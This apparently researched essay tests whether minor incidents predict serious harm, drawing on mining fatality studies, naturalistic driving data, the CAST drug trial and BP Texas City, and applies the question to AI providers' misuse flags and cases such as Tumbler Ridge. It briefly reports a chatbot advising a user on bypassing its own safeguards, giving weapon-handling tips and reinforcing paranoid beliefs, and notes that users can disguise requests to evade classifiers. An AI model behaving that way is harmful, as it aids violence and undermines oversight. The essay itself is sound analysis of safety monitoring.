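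Some of the fall in minor injuries may reflect under-reporting, since a sprained wrist is easier to hide than a death. Rebbitt cites researchers who blame poor reporting for the broken link between injuries and deaths. Rebbitt also cites a study by Mendeloff and Burns. "States with low nonfatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice versa" found the inverse relationship its title describes. Differences in how fully states record injuries are a more plausible explanation than minor injuries making a state safer. If that is the reason, the national figures are weaker evidence against Heinrich than they look. They are still evidence against treating a falling count of minor injuries as proof that deaths will fall.

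Pressure to report low numbers could even make things worse. Yorio and colleagues describe research in the construction industry, including Saloniemi and Oksanen's, in which efforts to push a low injury count towards zero were associated with a higher likelihood of deaths. One explanation is that staff learn to hide problems, so hazards accumulate while the record looks good.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers, is the standard example. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, and managers took that as a sign of safety while the risk of a large release of flammable liquid was growing. An injury rate mostly counts events such as falls, cuts and strains, so it doesn't change when a level gauge stops working or when operators get used to overfilling a tower. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded, in a passage that Yorio and colleagues quote,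 that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". It also advised regulators not to rely on injury data when choosing which sites to inspect.

This refinery shows that a site can have a good injury record and a serious process hazard at the same time, which is why the API standard has refineries count leaks and demands on safety systems separately from injuries. One refinery can't show that a low injury rate usually means hidden danger.

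### Deaths at 27,446 mines

Most of the evidence so far compares whole industries or countries. A manager would find it more useful to know whether a mine that has more minor accidents than usual one year is more likely to have a death the next. Yorio and Moore, researchers at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), studied this using reports that mines must send to the federal mine safety regulator. They followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel mines, and a fifth were coal mines.

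There were 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The data cover roughly 200,000 mine-years, so the average chance of a fatal year was about 1 in 300. For each class of lesser event, Yorio and Moore fitted a model of this form:

log odds of a death at a mine in year t = B₀ + B₁ × (events of that class at the same mine in year t − 1)

For each extra event the year before, the odds of a death are multiplied by e^B₁, called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. When deaths are this rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same.

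They also fitted a fifth model that included all four classes and the number of hours worked at the mine. A mine with more workers tends to have more accidents of every kind.

| Class of event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, class on its own | Odds ratio, with hours worked and the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
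| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each class predicted deaths on its own. One extra disabling injury raised the odds of a death the next year more than sixfold, though for an average mine that is only an increase from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 45. One extra near miss raised the odds by 8%.

Much of this disappears in the fifth model. The odds ratio for disabling injuries drops from 6.63 to 1.37, and two classes of injury no longer predict deaths. Doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%, so much of what the simple counts had measured was the size of the mine. Yorio and Moore warn that this model may also hide some real effects, because hours and injuries rise together and the model can't fully separate their effects.

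The classes don't follow the pyramid's order either. In the simple models, injuries that kept people off work were a weaker warning than injuries that didn't. Yorio and Moore calculate that it would take about 83 near misses to match the effect of one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, and 1.08 to the 25th power is 6.8, so about 25 near misses would be enough. With the figures from the fifth model, 16 would be enough. A ratio that changes this much with the choice of model is no use as a rule of thumb, and Yorio and Moore themselves say that a fixed ratio isn't realistic.

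They then sorted mines by a different measure of severity, the total number of days that injured workers lost or spent on restricted duty, and compared them with mines that had no such days. These figures include the journal's March 2018 corrections.

| Lost or restricted days in the previous year | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
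| 17 to 100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Here the risk rises steadily, as the pyramid suggests. It also rises when Yorio and Moore use the average lost days per incident, although after allowing for hours worked, only mines averaging more than ten days differ significantly from mines with none (odds ratio 1.64). But they chose the boundaries between the groups after trying several, which makes a tidy pattern more likely. The total also mixes severity with frequency, since a mine can pass 100 days with one crushed leg or 40 sprains.

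The warning works only over a long period. When Yorio and Moore used the previous month's events instead of the previous year's, no class of event predicted deaths. In most months, most mines had neither an accident nor a death, so the data may have been too sparse to show a relationship. Either way, the study supports using near misses to decide which mines need attention over the next year, but not as an alarm for the next few weeks.

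### The later mining study

Yorio and colleagues repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, a sample that overlaps with the earlier one. This time they had 413 fatal events and fitted a separate model for each class of lesser event, with hours worked included in each. In a reversal of the earlier result, injuries with lost or restricted days predicted deaths (odds ratio 1.02), as did other reportable injuries (1.04), but permanently disabling injuries didn't.

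The reversal may mean less than it seems to. The earlier model included all four classes at once, while each later model included only one, which could explain why the two milder classes became significant. For disabling injuries, the plausible ranges overlap considerably (1.05 to 1.82 in the first study and 0.83 to 1.54 in the second), and the second study had only 1,010 such injuries. Still, the second study gives little support to a manager who decided, based on the first, to watch only disabling injuries.

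Near misses were the only class of incident that predicted deaths in both studies after adjusting for hours worked. In the later study, the odds ratio was 1.03 for each additional near miss.

Yorio and colleagues also tested whether deaths predict later incidents. In the year after a death, a mine's count of near misses was 67% higher, while none of the three injury counts changed significantly. The most likely explanation is that a death makes people more willing to report. This complicates the main finding. Suppose a dangerous mine has a death in 2008, reports more near misses in 2009 and has another death in 2010. The additional reports came before the second death but may have been partly a result of the first.

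### How a count can predict deaths without a way to prevent them

Lesser events can predict deaths even if there is no fixed ratio between the two and even if preventing the lesser events saves nobody. For example, suppose there are 100 well-run mines and 100 badly run ones, all of the same size. Each well-run mine has five hand injuries a year and a 1% chance of a death, usually from a truck. Bad management doubles both figures, to ten hand injuries and a 2% chance of a death.

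An inspector who knows only how many hand injuries each mine has can pick out the more dangerous mines. Then every mine buys better gloves, and hand injuries fall by 80%, to one a year at the well-run mines and two at the others. The trucks are as dangerous as before, so the same number of people die. The inspector can still identify the riskier mines from the count, but there are now 100 hand injuries for every fatal year instead of 500.

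If only the badly run mines buy the gloves, they will have two hand injuries a year, while the well-run mines will have five. An inspector who relies on the injury count will then wrongly prioritize the well-run mines.

If the badly run mines replaced their managers instead, hand injuries and deaths would both fall. Whether cutting minor events saves lives therefore depends on how a company cuts them. Gloves prevent one kind of injury, better management may reduce many kinds of accident, and pressuring workers to keep quiet reduces only the number of reports.

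*Heinrich Revisited*, by Moore and colleagues, uses the same 2000–2012 data and argues correctly that near misses can predict deaths without sharing a cause with them. But it goes too far in saying that reducing near misses should be expected to reduce deaths anyway, perhaps because the effort improves a mine's whole safety culture. That may well happen, but the study only compared mines with different numbers of near misses and didn't test what happened when a mine set out to reduce them. The same five researchers are more careful in their later paper, where they say that the relationship isn't evidence of direct causation and that a company which concentrates on minor events may neglect the risks that kill.

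An AI provider could make the same mistake with safety flags. If a provider changed its chatbot so that people made fewer violent jokes, there would be fewer flags, but the change wouldn't stop anyone who was planning an attack.

### Counting only what could have killed

Some safety specialists think companies should concentrate on near misses that could have killed someone instead of treating all near misses alike. Michael Taubitz, who was global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the hazards behind the company's deaths had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers believed in the pyramid, and he found it hard to interest them in anything else.

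Manuele explains that the causes of rare disasters seldom appear in records of frequent accidents, but a frequent accident may still be a warning sign of a severe one if it involves a large source of energy, such as a moving vehicle or a live electrical contact. If one wrench falls from a workbench and another from the tenth floor, and both miss everyone, a simple count gives them equal weight even though only the second could easily have killed someone. In 2013 Manuele called for fairly drastic changes in risk management to prioritize preventing deaths and serious injuries.

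Nash describes an early attempt to study such cases directly. Seventeen companies shared 72 deaths and near-deaths with ORC Worldwide, a consultancy. Contractors were involved in 33 of them, a far higher share than Nash would expect from the number of contractors. Investigators cited poor equipment design, hazardous conditions and machinery as contributing causes 55 or 56 times each. But the most common remedies were retraining (41 mentions) and new procedures (40). Companies modified equipment 28 times and switched to less hazardous tools or materials three times. The sample is small and the companies chose what to share, but this mismatch between causes and remedies would be hard to find in several thousand reports of minor injuries such as cut fingers.

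The mining studies offer some indirect support. Mines must report events such as explosions, long entrapments, hoist failures and unplanned roof falls, but not every dropped tool. About three-quarters of the near misses in Yorio and Moore's data were falls of rock from a roof or a working face that could easily have killed someone. So in both studies, the class of event that predicted deaths consisted mostly of near misses that could have caused serious harm.

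That doesn't prove that the potential to kill was the reason, because neither study had a comparison group of trivial near misses. They also didn't show that roof falls predict deaths from roof falls in particular. Moore and colleagues had too few deaths from each type of accident to model the types separately.

Reviewers may also disagree about which incidents "could have killed" someone, and a manager who wants a good record has a reason to call a near miss trivial. A strict filter can also remove early signs that look harmless. The Davis-Besse plant had to keep cleaning its clogged air coolers while the reactor lid corroded. Nobody was in immediate danger, so a reviewer looking for near-deaths would probably have passed over the coolers.

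Companies can still use the total count of events, including trivial ones, as long as they don't treat it as a forecast. Rebbitt suggests that each company work out its own normal ratios and look into any sudden change. If a site usually files 20 near-miss reports for every injury and the figure drops to five, workers may have stopped reporting. The mining studies support choosing which site to inspect next year by comparing lesser events, adjusted for hours worked, though each extra near miss adds only 2% or 3% to the odds of a death. For learning how people might die, the best evidence favours studying near misses that involve the same hazard as the deaths. An AI provider would therefore compare a flag about nerve agents with earlier cases of chemical weapons misuse rather than with the total number of flags.

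## What makes a leading indicator valid?

The mining studies found that a count can be statistically linked to later deaths and still be of little use as a warning. A measure has to pass five tests before a manager can rely on it as a leading indicator.

1. It changes before the harm occurs. Brake pads wear out before a crash, while the repair bill arrives afterwards.
2. It predicts harm better than exposure alone. If a bus company's near misses double in a month when its buses drive twice as far, the mileage may predict the number of crashes just as well.
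3. It leaves enough time to act. A river gauge that gives a town six hours' warning of a flood allows an evacuation, but two minutes' warning doesn't.
4. It means the same thing from month to month. If a hospital lowers its definition of a fever from 38°C to 37.5°C, it will record more fevers even if its patients are no sicker.
5. It still predicts harm once people act on it. If managers earn a bonus for the number of staff they train, they can shorten the course and train more people, and the number stops being a sign of safety.

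### Leading or lagging?

Many definitions, including the one in YHEC's *Scoping Review of Leading Indicators* (2024), contain the first test, but in practice it can be hard to tell which measures pass it.

*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) examines two influential documents, including the report of James Baker's panel on BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion. The panel described lagging indicators as counts of injuries, incidents and damage, but its examples included leaks and failed alarms, which often come before any harm.

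The other document, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, is no more consistent. Suppose an engineer finds a broken safety alarm during a routine check. By the guide's formal definition, a count of such failures is a leading indicator, because engineers found them in routine checks. But the guide also treats measures of outcomes as lagging, and a broken alarm is an outcome of poor maintenance. One of its examples of a lagging indicator includes alarms that fail during testing.

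Hopkins, a sociologist, concluded that it hardly matters whether an indicator is labeled leading or lagging. He thinks companies should measure how well their safety controls work, using events that are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. A country's coal industry may have enough deaths each year to show whether safety is improving. A single refinery can go years without one, so its managers need to count something more common, such as leaks. Hopkins would move back from the accident only as far as necessary to find events that are frequent enough. By that rule, AI providers have a reason to look at flags only because serious incidents are so rare.

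He also distinguishes performance indicators from warning signs. Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, had an incident involving unusually cold temperatures before an explosion there. The company should have treated the incident as a warning, but it was too odd to track as a monthly rate. Likewise, a reviewer can be right to worry about one strange conversation even if the number of flags doesn't predict misuse.

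The journal *Safety Science* published responses to the paper from academics and practitioners, who sometimes disagreed about the distinction, along with Hopkins's *Reply to comments* (2009). Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues (2024) cite two of the respondents, Mearns and Hudson, among others, for a definition based on the "bowtie" diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Leading indicators come before the event and lagging indicators after it. Bayramova and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for every indicator. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on which event goes in the middle. A count of usable weapon instructions that a chatbot has given out is leading if the event is an attack, but lagging if the event is the failure of a classifier.

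Some measures change both before and after harm. Yorio and colleagues describe a study in which Kongsvik and colleagues asked 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations how seriously their workplace took safety. The answers predicted incidents over the next 12 months, but incidents over the previous 12 months also predicted the answers. Lingard and colleagues found a similar two-way relationship between safety briefings and injuries on an infrastructure project. So even a measure that appears on a list of leading indicators passes the first test only if dated records show it changing before the harm.

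### Near-crashes in 100 cars

Hopkins's approach works only if the common events are a good guide to the rare ones. Road safety researchers have been able to check this directly because they can film both. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from 100 cars in and around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. Cameras, radar and motion sensors in the cars recorded 109 main drivers, and some of their friends and relatives, for about a year.

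The researchers counted any measurable contact with an object, vehicle, person or animal as a crash. They counted a near-crash when someone had to brake, swerve or accelerate almost as hard as the vehicle allowed to avoid a crash. Nobody could watch all the video, so software picked out moments such as hard braking. The team set the triggers low so that they would miss very few events, and staff then checked more than 110,000 of these moments. They found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data. Anthropic's first-stage probe also has a low threshold and many false alarms, but the road researchers had a big advantage because the video showed whether the car hit anything.

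For 234 drivers, Guo and colleagues fitted this model:

log(expected crashes) = −2.31 + 0.21 × (number of near-crashes)

Each additional near-crash multiplies the expected number of crashes by e^0.21, or 1.23. A driver with no near-crashes has 0.10 expected crashes over the study, and a driver with five has 0.28.

The model doesn't show that near-crashes pass the first two tests for a leading indicator. It has no term for miles driven, and people who drive more tend to have more near-crashes and more crashes. It also counts both over the same period, so some of the near-crashes may have happened after the crashes they are supposed to predict.

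Differences in exposure can make the link between an indicator and an outcome look much stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues report an almost perfect straight-line relationship between near-crashes and crashes across four types of road surface (R² = 0.99). But most driving takes place on dry roads, which had 654 of the near-crashes and 51 of the crashes, and that one data point largely determines the line. Dry roads had about 13 near-crashes for every crash and snowy roads had only one, although the snow figure is based on only four of each.

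The ratio also varied by type of conflict. The table gives some of the types.

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| The vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| The vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| No other vehicle, such as running off the road | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| An object in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Oncoming traffic | 0 | 27 | – |
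| A pedestrian | 0 | 6 | – |

A driver's total number of near-crashes is therefore informative about tailgating and lane changes but much less so about running off the road, which was a more common way to crash. No crashes involved oncoming traffic or pedestrians, so there was no way to test the link between near-crashes and crashes for these collisions, which can easily kill someone.

Even within one type of event, crashes and near-crashes could differ. Seven of the 15 crashes into a vehicle ahead happened on roads that weren't dry, compared with 46 of the 380 near-crashes (12%). The crashes also had more contributing factors, such as distraction or bad weather, with an average of 2.9 compared with 2.3 for near-crashes. Drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which the analysis records whether they did, but in only five of 14 crashes. This last difference is partly due to the definition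 of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action.

The definition may also explain why near-crashes understate some dangers. Guo and colleagues compared crashes with about 17,000 random six-second clips of ordinary driving and estimated that drowsiness multiplied the odds of a crash by 7.1. When they added near-crashes, the estimate fell to 4.3. The estimate for slippery roads fell from 3.1 to 1.6, and the estimates for the other three risk factors they examined also fell. A sleepy driver is less likely to swerve in time, so more of that driver's mistakes end in crashes. Safety flags could have a similar bias if the people most capable of causing harm are also the best at wording their requests innocently.

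Near-crashes did make the estimates more precise, narrowing the 95% confidence interval for drowsiness from 3.9–12.9 to 3.5–5.4. Guo and colleagues reasonably conclude that near-crashes are useful for identifying risk factors when crashes are scarce, if researchers remember that the estimates are probably too low. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a later study from Virginia Tech, supports their use specifically for events of high and moderate severity. The original study provides little evidence about severe crashes, since only five of its 69 crashes involved a police-reported injury or an inflated airbag, and 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police.

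### How little a small count says

American companies often judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). This is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses above a certain severity, such as those needing more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested this rate in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, using 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. They reported a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right because it would require about 109 million full-time workers. They may have meant 3.26 billion.

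They used each company's past rates to build a formula and tested how well it predicted other rates. The best model was right in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they describe the rate as "96-98% random". That figure partly reflects their models, and one with more information about the work or the weather might do better. Still, they needed at least 100 months of data for reasonable predictions, which is far too long for a manager who wants to know whether last year's changes worked.

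They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. They could have missed a weak one, because deaths are rare and, in the mining studies, an extra lesser event typically added only a few per cent to the odds of a death. But a link this hard to detect in 15 years of data from ten companies is no use for comparing two contractors.

Much of the randomness comes from small numbers. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

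P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A company that averages one injury a year has a 37% chance of none in a given year, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Its injury count can rise from zero one year to two or more the next without any change in how the company operates.

The same reasoning gives a range for the true average when only the count is known. Hallowell and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which for rare events is approximately:

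k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)

Suppose an AI provider knows of four serious incidents in a year. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying yearly rate is 5.92 ± 1.96 × √4.96, or about 1.6 to 10.3. The count could double to eight the next year without any change in that rate. If the rate were constant, 12 incidents would split at least that unevenly between two years about 39% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because attackers sometimes copy one another, which means the incidents aren't always independent.

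Sub-threshold flags, by contrast, are numerous enough to measure precisely. For a count of 54,500 cleared escalations, Poisson variation is less than 1% either way, so even a small rise would look statistically significant. But the provider could still have only four incidents with which to check whether the flags predict anything.

### Changing the marker without changing the outcome

Even a measure that predicts harm well can be the wrong thing to reduce. Medical researchers call this the problem of surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a marker, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because the marker changes sooner.

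Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, doctors knew that these people had a higher risk of sudden death. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors didn't know whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would reduce that risk. The researchers selected patients in whom a drug suppressed the beats, then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo.

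The CAST investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the treatment was supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

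*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients, with no indication of the effect. It became apparent only in a randomized comparison.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published a way to decide when a marker can replace an outcome in a trial. Researchers usually summarize it as four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the marker.
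2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The marker is associated with the outcome.
4. Once the marker is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate marker and T for the true outcome, the fourth criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The fourth criterion requires the marker to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The extra heartbeats met the first three criteria, since the drugs suppressed them, the drugs raised the death rate, and people with more of them were more likely to die. They failed the fourth, because if the risk of death had depended only on the extra beats, suppressing them would have saved lives. The drugs must have harmed patients in some other way that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

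The fourth criterion is very demanding, and a marker that meets it for one treatment may fail it for another. For a provider, a "treatment" might be refusing more questions about explosives. If users respond by disguising their questions, the number of flags will fall and the provider will find it harder to spot the few users who are dangerous.

Rewards can also stop a measure from tracking danger. Hopkins warns that once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to manage the measure instead of the risk. At Texas City, the safety part of managers' bonuses depended on deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not on leaks. The refinery's recorded injury rate fell to a third of the industry average, and BP paid the whole workforce extra for the improvement in 2004. Three workers died that year, but the injury rate excluded deaths. Meanwhile, annual leaks and spills rose from 399 in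 2002 to 607 in 2004. Hopkins therefore prefers counts of equipment failures to counts of safety activities, because a manager can shorten a training course in good conscience but has to be dishonest to hide a failure.

### The tests for safety flags

For sub-threshold flags, the five tests become more specific.

| Test | What a provider would have to show |
|---|---|
| Changes before the harm | The system recorded the flags before the incident, and staff didn't find them by searching the account afterwards |
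| Beats exposure | Flags separate dangerous accounts from harmless ones that are equally active |
| Leaves time to act | The gap between the flags and the attack is longer than a review and a referral take |
| Keeps its meaning | A fixed set of exchanges produces about the same flags after every change to the classifier or threshold |
| Survives use | Flags still predict incidents after users learn that flags have consequences |

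Successful action can make a good indicator look bad, which complicates the fifth test. Plots that the police stop still count as serious incidents, but a plan that a user quietly abandons after a ban can't be counted. The flag would then count as a false alarm, and the provider would underestimate how well its flags predict harm.

The evidence a provider needs also depends on how it plans to use the flags. If it is choosing which accounts a person should review, the flags only need to predict harm, but if it wants to prevent attacks by stopping the flagged behaviour, it needs evidence that the behaviour contributes to them. Refusing to give working instructions for a nerve agent could prevent an attack even if the flag is almost useless for predicting harm because nearly everyone who asks is harmless.

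## Do people who misuse AI seriously set off weaker flags first?

Some of them do. OpenAI flagged and banned a ChatGPT account eight months before its owner killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. For most other known attacks and scams that involved a chatbot, it isn't clear from published accounts whether a classifier flagged anything before the harm. Even a long list of cases like Tumbler Ridge couldn't show how often similar flags aren't followed by harm.

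### Does the common-cause hypothesis fit deliberate misuse?

Heinrich's pyramid is most convincing where luck decides how bad an accident is. A builder who keeps dropping wrenches from scaffolding will probably injure someone eventually, because he doesn't choose whether they hit anyone. But a novelist who asks ChatGPT about poisons every day for a year won't poison anyone, because the harm depends on intent rather than luck and the novelist doesn't intend any.

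Luck affects the outcome more once somebody attacks. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) notes that some mass shootings were less deadly because a gun failed. An attack that fails for that reason is a near miss in the same sense as the dropped wrench. But most sub-threshold flags probably come from people who never attempt anything.

OpenAI says people mention violence to ChatGPT for a range of reasons, including fiction, history, politics and personal fears. The table gives some invented examples.

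| User | Possible request | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | How a character could poison a rival | A chapter |
| Researcher or journalist | How past attackers chose their targets | An article |
| Curious person | What a nerve agent does to the body | Nothing |
| Distressed or angry person | Help with a message wishing an ex-partner dead | Usually nothing, occasionally self-harm or violence |
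| Person testing limits | Weapon instructions, to see whether the chatbot refuses | A screenshot |
| Person planning harm | Any of the above | Possibly an attack |

The case in the last row is hard for a classifier to judge. The Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to stop a common rifle from jamming and mentioned a plan to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave detailed tips and some encouragement. The reporter was testing the safeguards, but someone preparing an attack could have typed the same words.

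The chance that a flag leads to a serious incident is therefore an average over very different groups:

P(serious incident | flag) = Σ P(group | flag) × P(serious incident | group)

The second probability is close to zero for novelists and much higher for people planning harm. If novelists produced 600 of every 1,000 flags and all moved to another chatbot, the provider would have 60% fewer flags but almost the same amount of danger.

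People can move between these groups, though. Mother Jones describes a lawsuit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Someone in that state might appear distressed in their conversations one month and dangerous the next. The common-cause hypothesis is most plausible for people who move from distress to violence, because the same grievance or fixation could produce both the early flags and the later attack.

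The link between weaker flags and serious misuse is much less plausible across different kinds of misuse, as Linda Bellamy found for different categories of workplace hazard. A romance scammer's early flags may help a provider recognize other scammers, but probably not people who want to make a nerve agent.

### Why planning might leave a trail

The best argument for treating some flags as precursors is that serious violence usually takes preparation. Mother Jones reports that a teenage boy in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. According to court documents, he made hundreds of queries, some about stabbing tactics and past mass killings. If he made 300 queries and each had an independent 1% chance of producing a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be 95%. Real queries aren't independent, because someone whose wording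 gets past a classifier once will often get past it again, but a long preparation still gives the classifier many chances to flag them.

Some people also reveal what they intend. Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a troubled person is likely to become violent, call this leakage. Mass shooters have often leaked their intentions on social media, where a friend or stranger could see the post and report it. A chatbot conversation can be longer and franker than a post, but normally only the provider can see it. People also reveal nonviolent crimes. One user in a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

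Persistence is a third source of warning. A threat assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around an account ban and carry on. Each return gives the provider another chance to notice them, if it can link the new account to the banned one.

The flagged conversations are precursors in the strict sense only if they make an attack more likely. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, thinks they can. She describes "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person finds validation in a chatbot and can put together a plan within minutes. Another specialist, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases, said getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. One leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases don't prove a chatbot alone can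 cause violence, since shooters usually have several motives and influences.

These specialists have seen many dangerous people, so their account of how planning develops is worth taking seriously. But they usually meet someone only after a colleague, relative or police officer has become worried. They rarely meet people who typed similar things and worried nobody, so their experience is a poor guide to how common such people are.

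### The Tumbler Ridge account

The main first-hand source on the Tumbler Ridge attack is a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, dated 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

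Staff disagreed about that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the user described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations multiple times that month.

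On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school, before killing themself. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found the user's second ChatGPT account and gave it to the police. O'Leary acknowledged that the company's existing system for detecting banned users who return had missed this one.

The June 2025 case met OpenAI's threshold for a ban but not for referral to the police. It was therefore sub-threshold only for referral, and it was an unusually strong flag because people had read the conversations and some had wanted to act. The case shows that a near-referral can come before an attack with enough time to intervene, but not that a middling score or an escalation that reviewers cleared can do the same. O'Leary doesn't mention whether the account set off any weaker flags before June, so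 even in this case nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the warnings grew stronger over time.

Less reliable reports describe what happened after the ban. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) relays a September Mother Jones article that did not disclose its sources. According to that article, ChatGPT gave the second account advice on getting around its own safeguards and then answered tactical questions about shootings. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, published in November, alleging that the attacker discussed graphic violent fantasies with ChatGPT in the months before the shooting.

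If these reports are accurate, the second account contained more for a classifier to detect. The classifier may have detected nothing, or its flags may have seemed minor because OpenAI didn't know it had already banned the same person. A vague question about guns is more worrying from someone who lost an account over violent scenarios than from someone with no such history.

The ban also made OpenAI's own records less informative. When a provider closes an account, it stops seeing what the person does unless it finds another account of theirs. If it records no further flags, the person may have lost interest, become better at avoiding detection or moved to another company's chatbot. A study that counted banned users as harmless if they drew no further flags would have counted the Tumbler Ridge attacker as harmless until February 2026.

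Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had visited the home in 2023 after the future attacker started a fire while on drugs. At one point they also confiscated guns there and later returned them, but those guns weren't used in the shooting. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) mentions a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall, apparently made by the same person. At Davis-Besse, one company had all the warning signs and failed to put them together, whereas before Tumbler Ridge the signs were spread across the police, the health services and at least two technology companies. A referral might at least have let the police combine OpenAI's information with their own.

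### Who OpenAI refers now

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's published policy was that it might refer a case if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

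The people who reached that conclusion knew what the user had gone on to do, and hindsight makes a warning easier to recognize. O'Leary doesn't say how many other accounts from the same month would now be referred to the police. If the number is five, the new criteria would have placed the attacker in a very small group, but if it is 5,000, the police would still have had to work out which user was dangerous.

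OpenAI referred a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI in 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on a USA Today report. In March he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, his jealousy and his hopes of getting back together. His messages soon turned to rape and murder, and he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning, not vague venting.

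The police then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. They arrested him in May, and on 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The plea deal gave him eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he must wear an electronic monitor for two years.

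This case fits the idea of escalation better than Tumbler Ridge does, because the messages went from heartbreak to death threats within about two months. But many people tell a chatbot about a painful break-up, and the published accounts don't say whether his early messages set off any flags. No one can know whether he would have attacked her, so whether a study counted the case as a success for the flags or a false alarm would depend on whether its definition of a serious incident covers a stalker with a stated plan to kill.

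OpenAI says that its referrals, which numbered more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI supports this claim with links to only two news stories and doesn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One story is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly told ChatGPT, in messages spread over two months, that he planned to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's messages. Without the replies, it is harder to tell a plan from fiction that the chatbot was helping to write.

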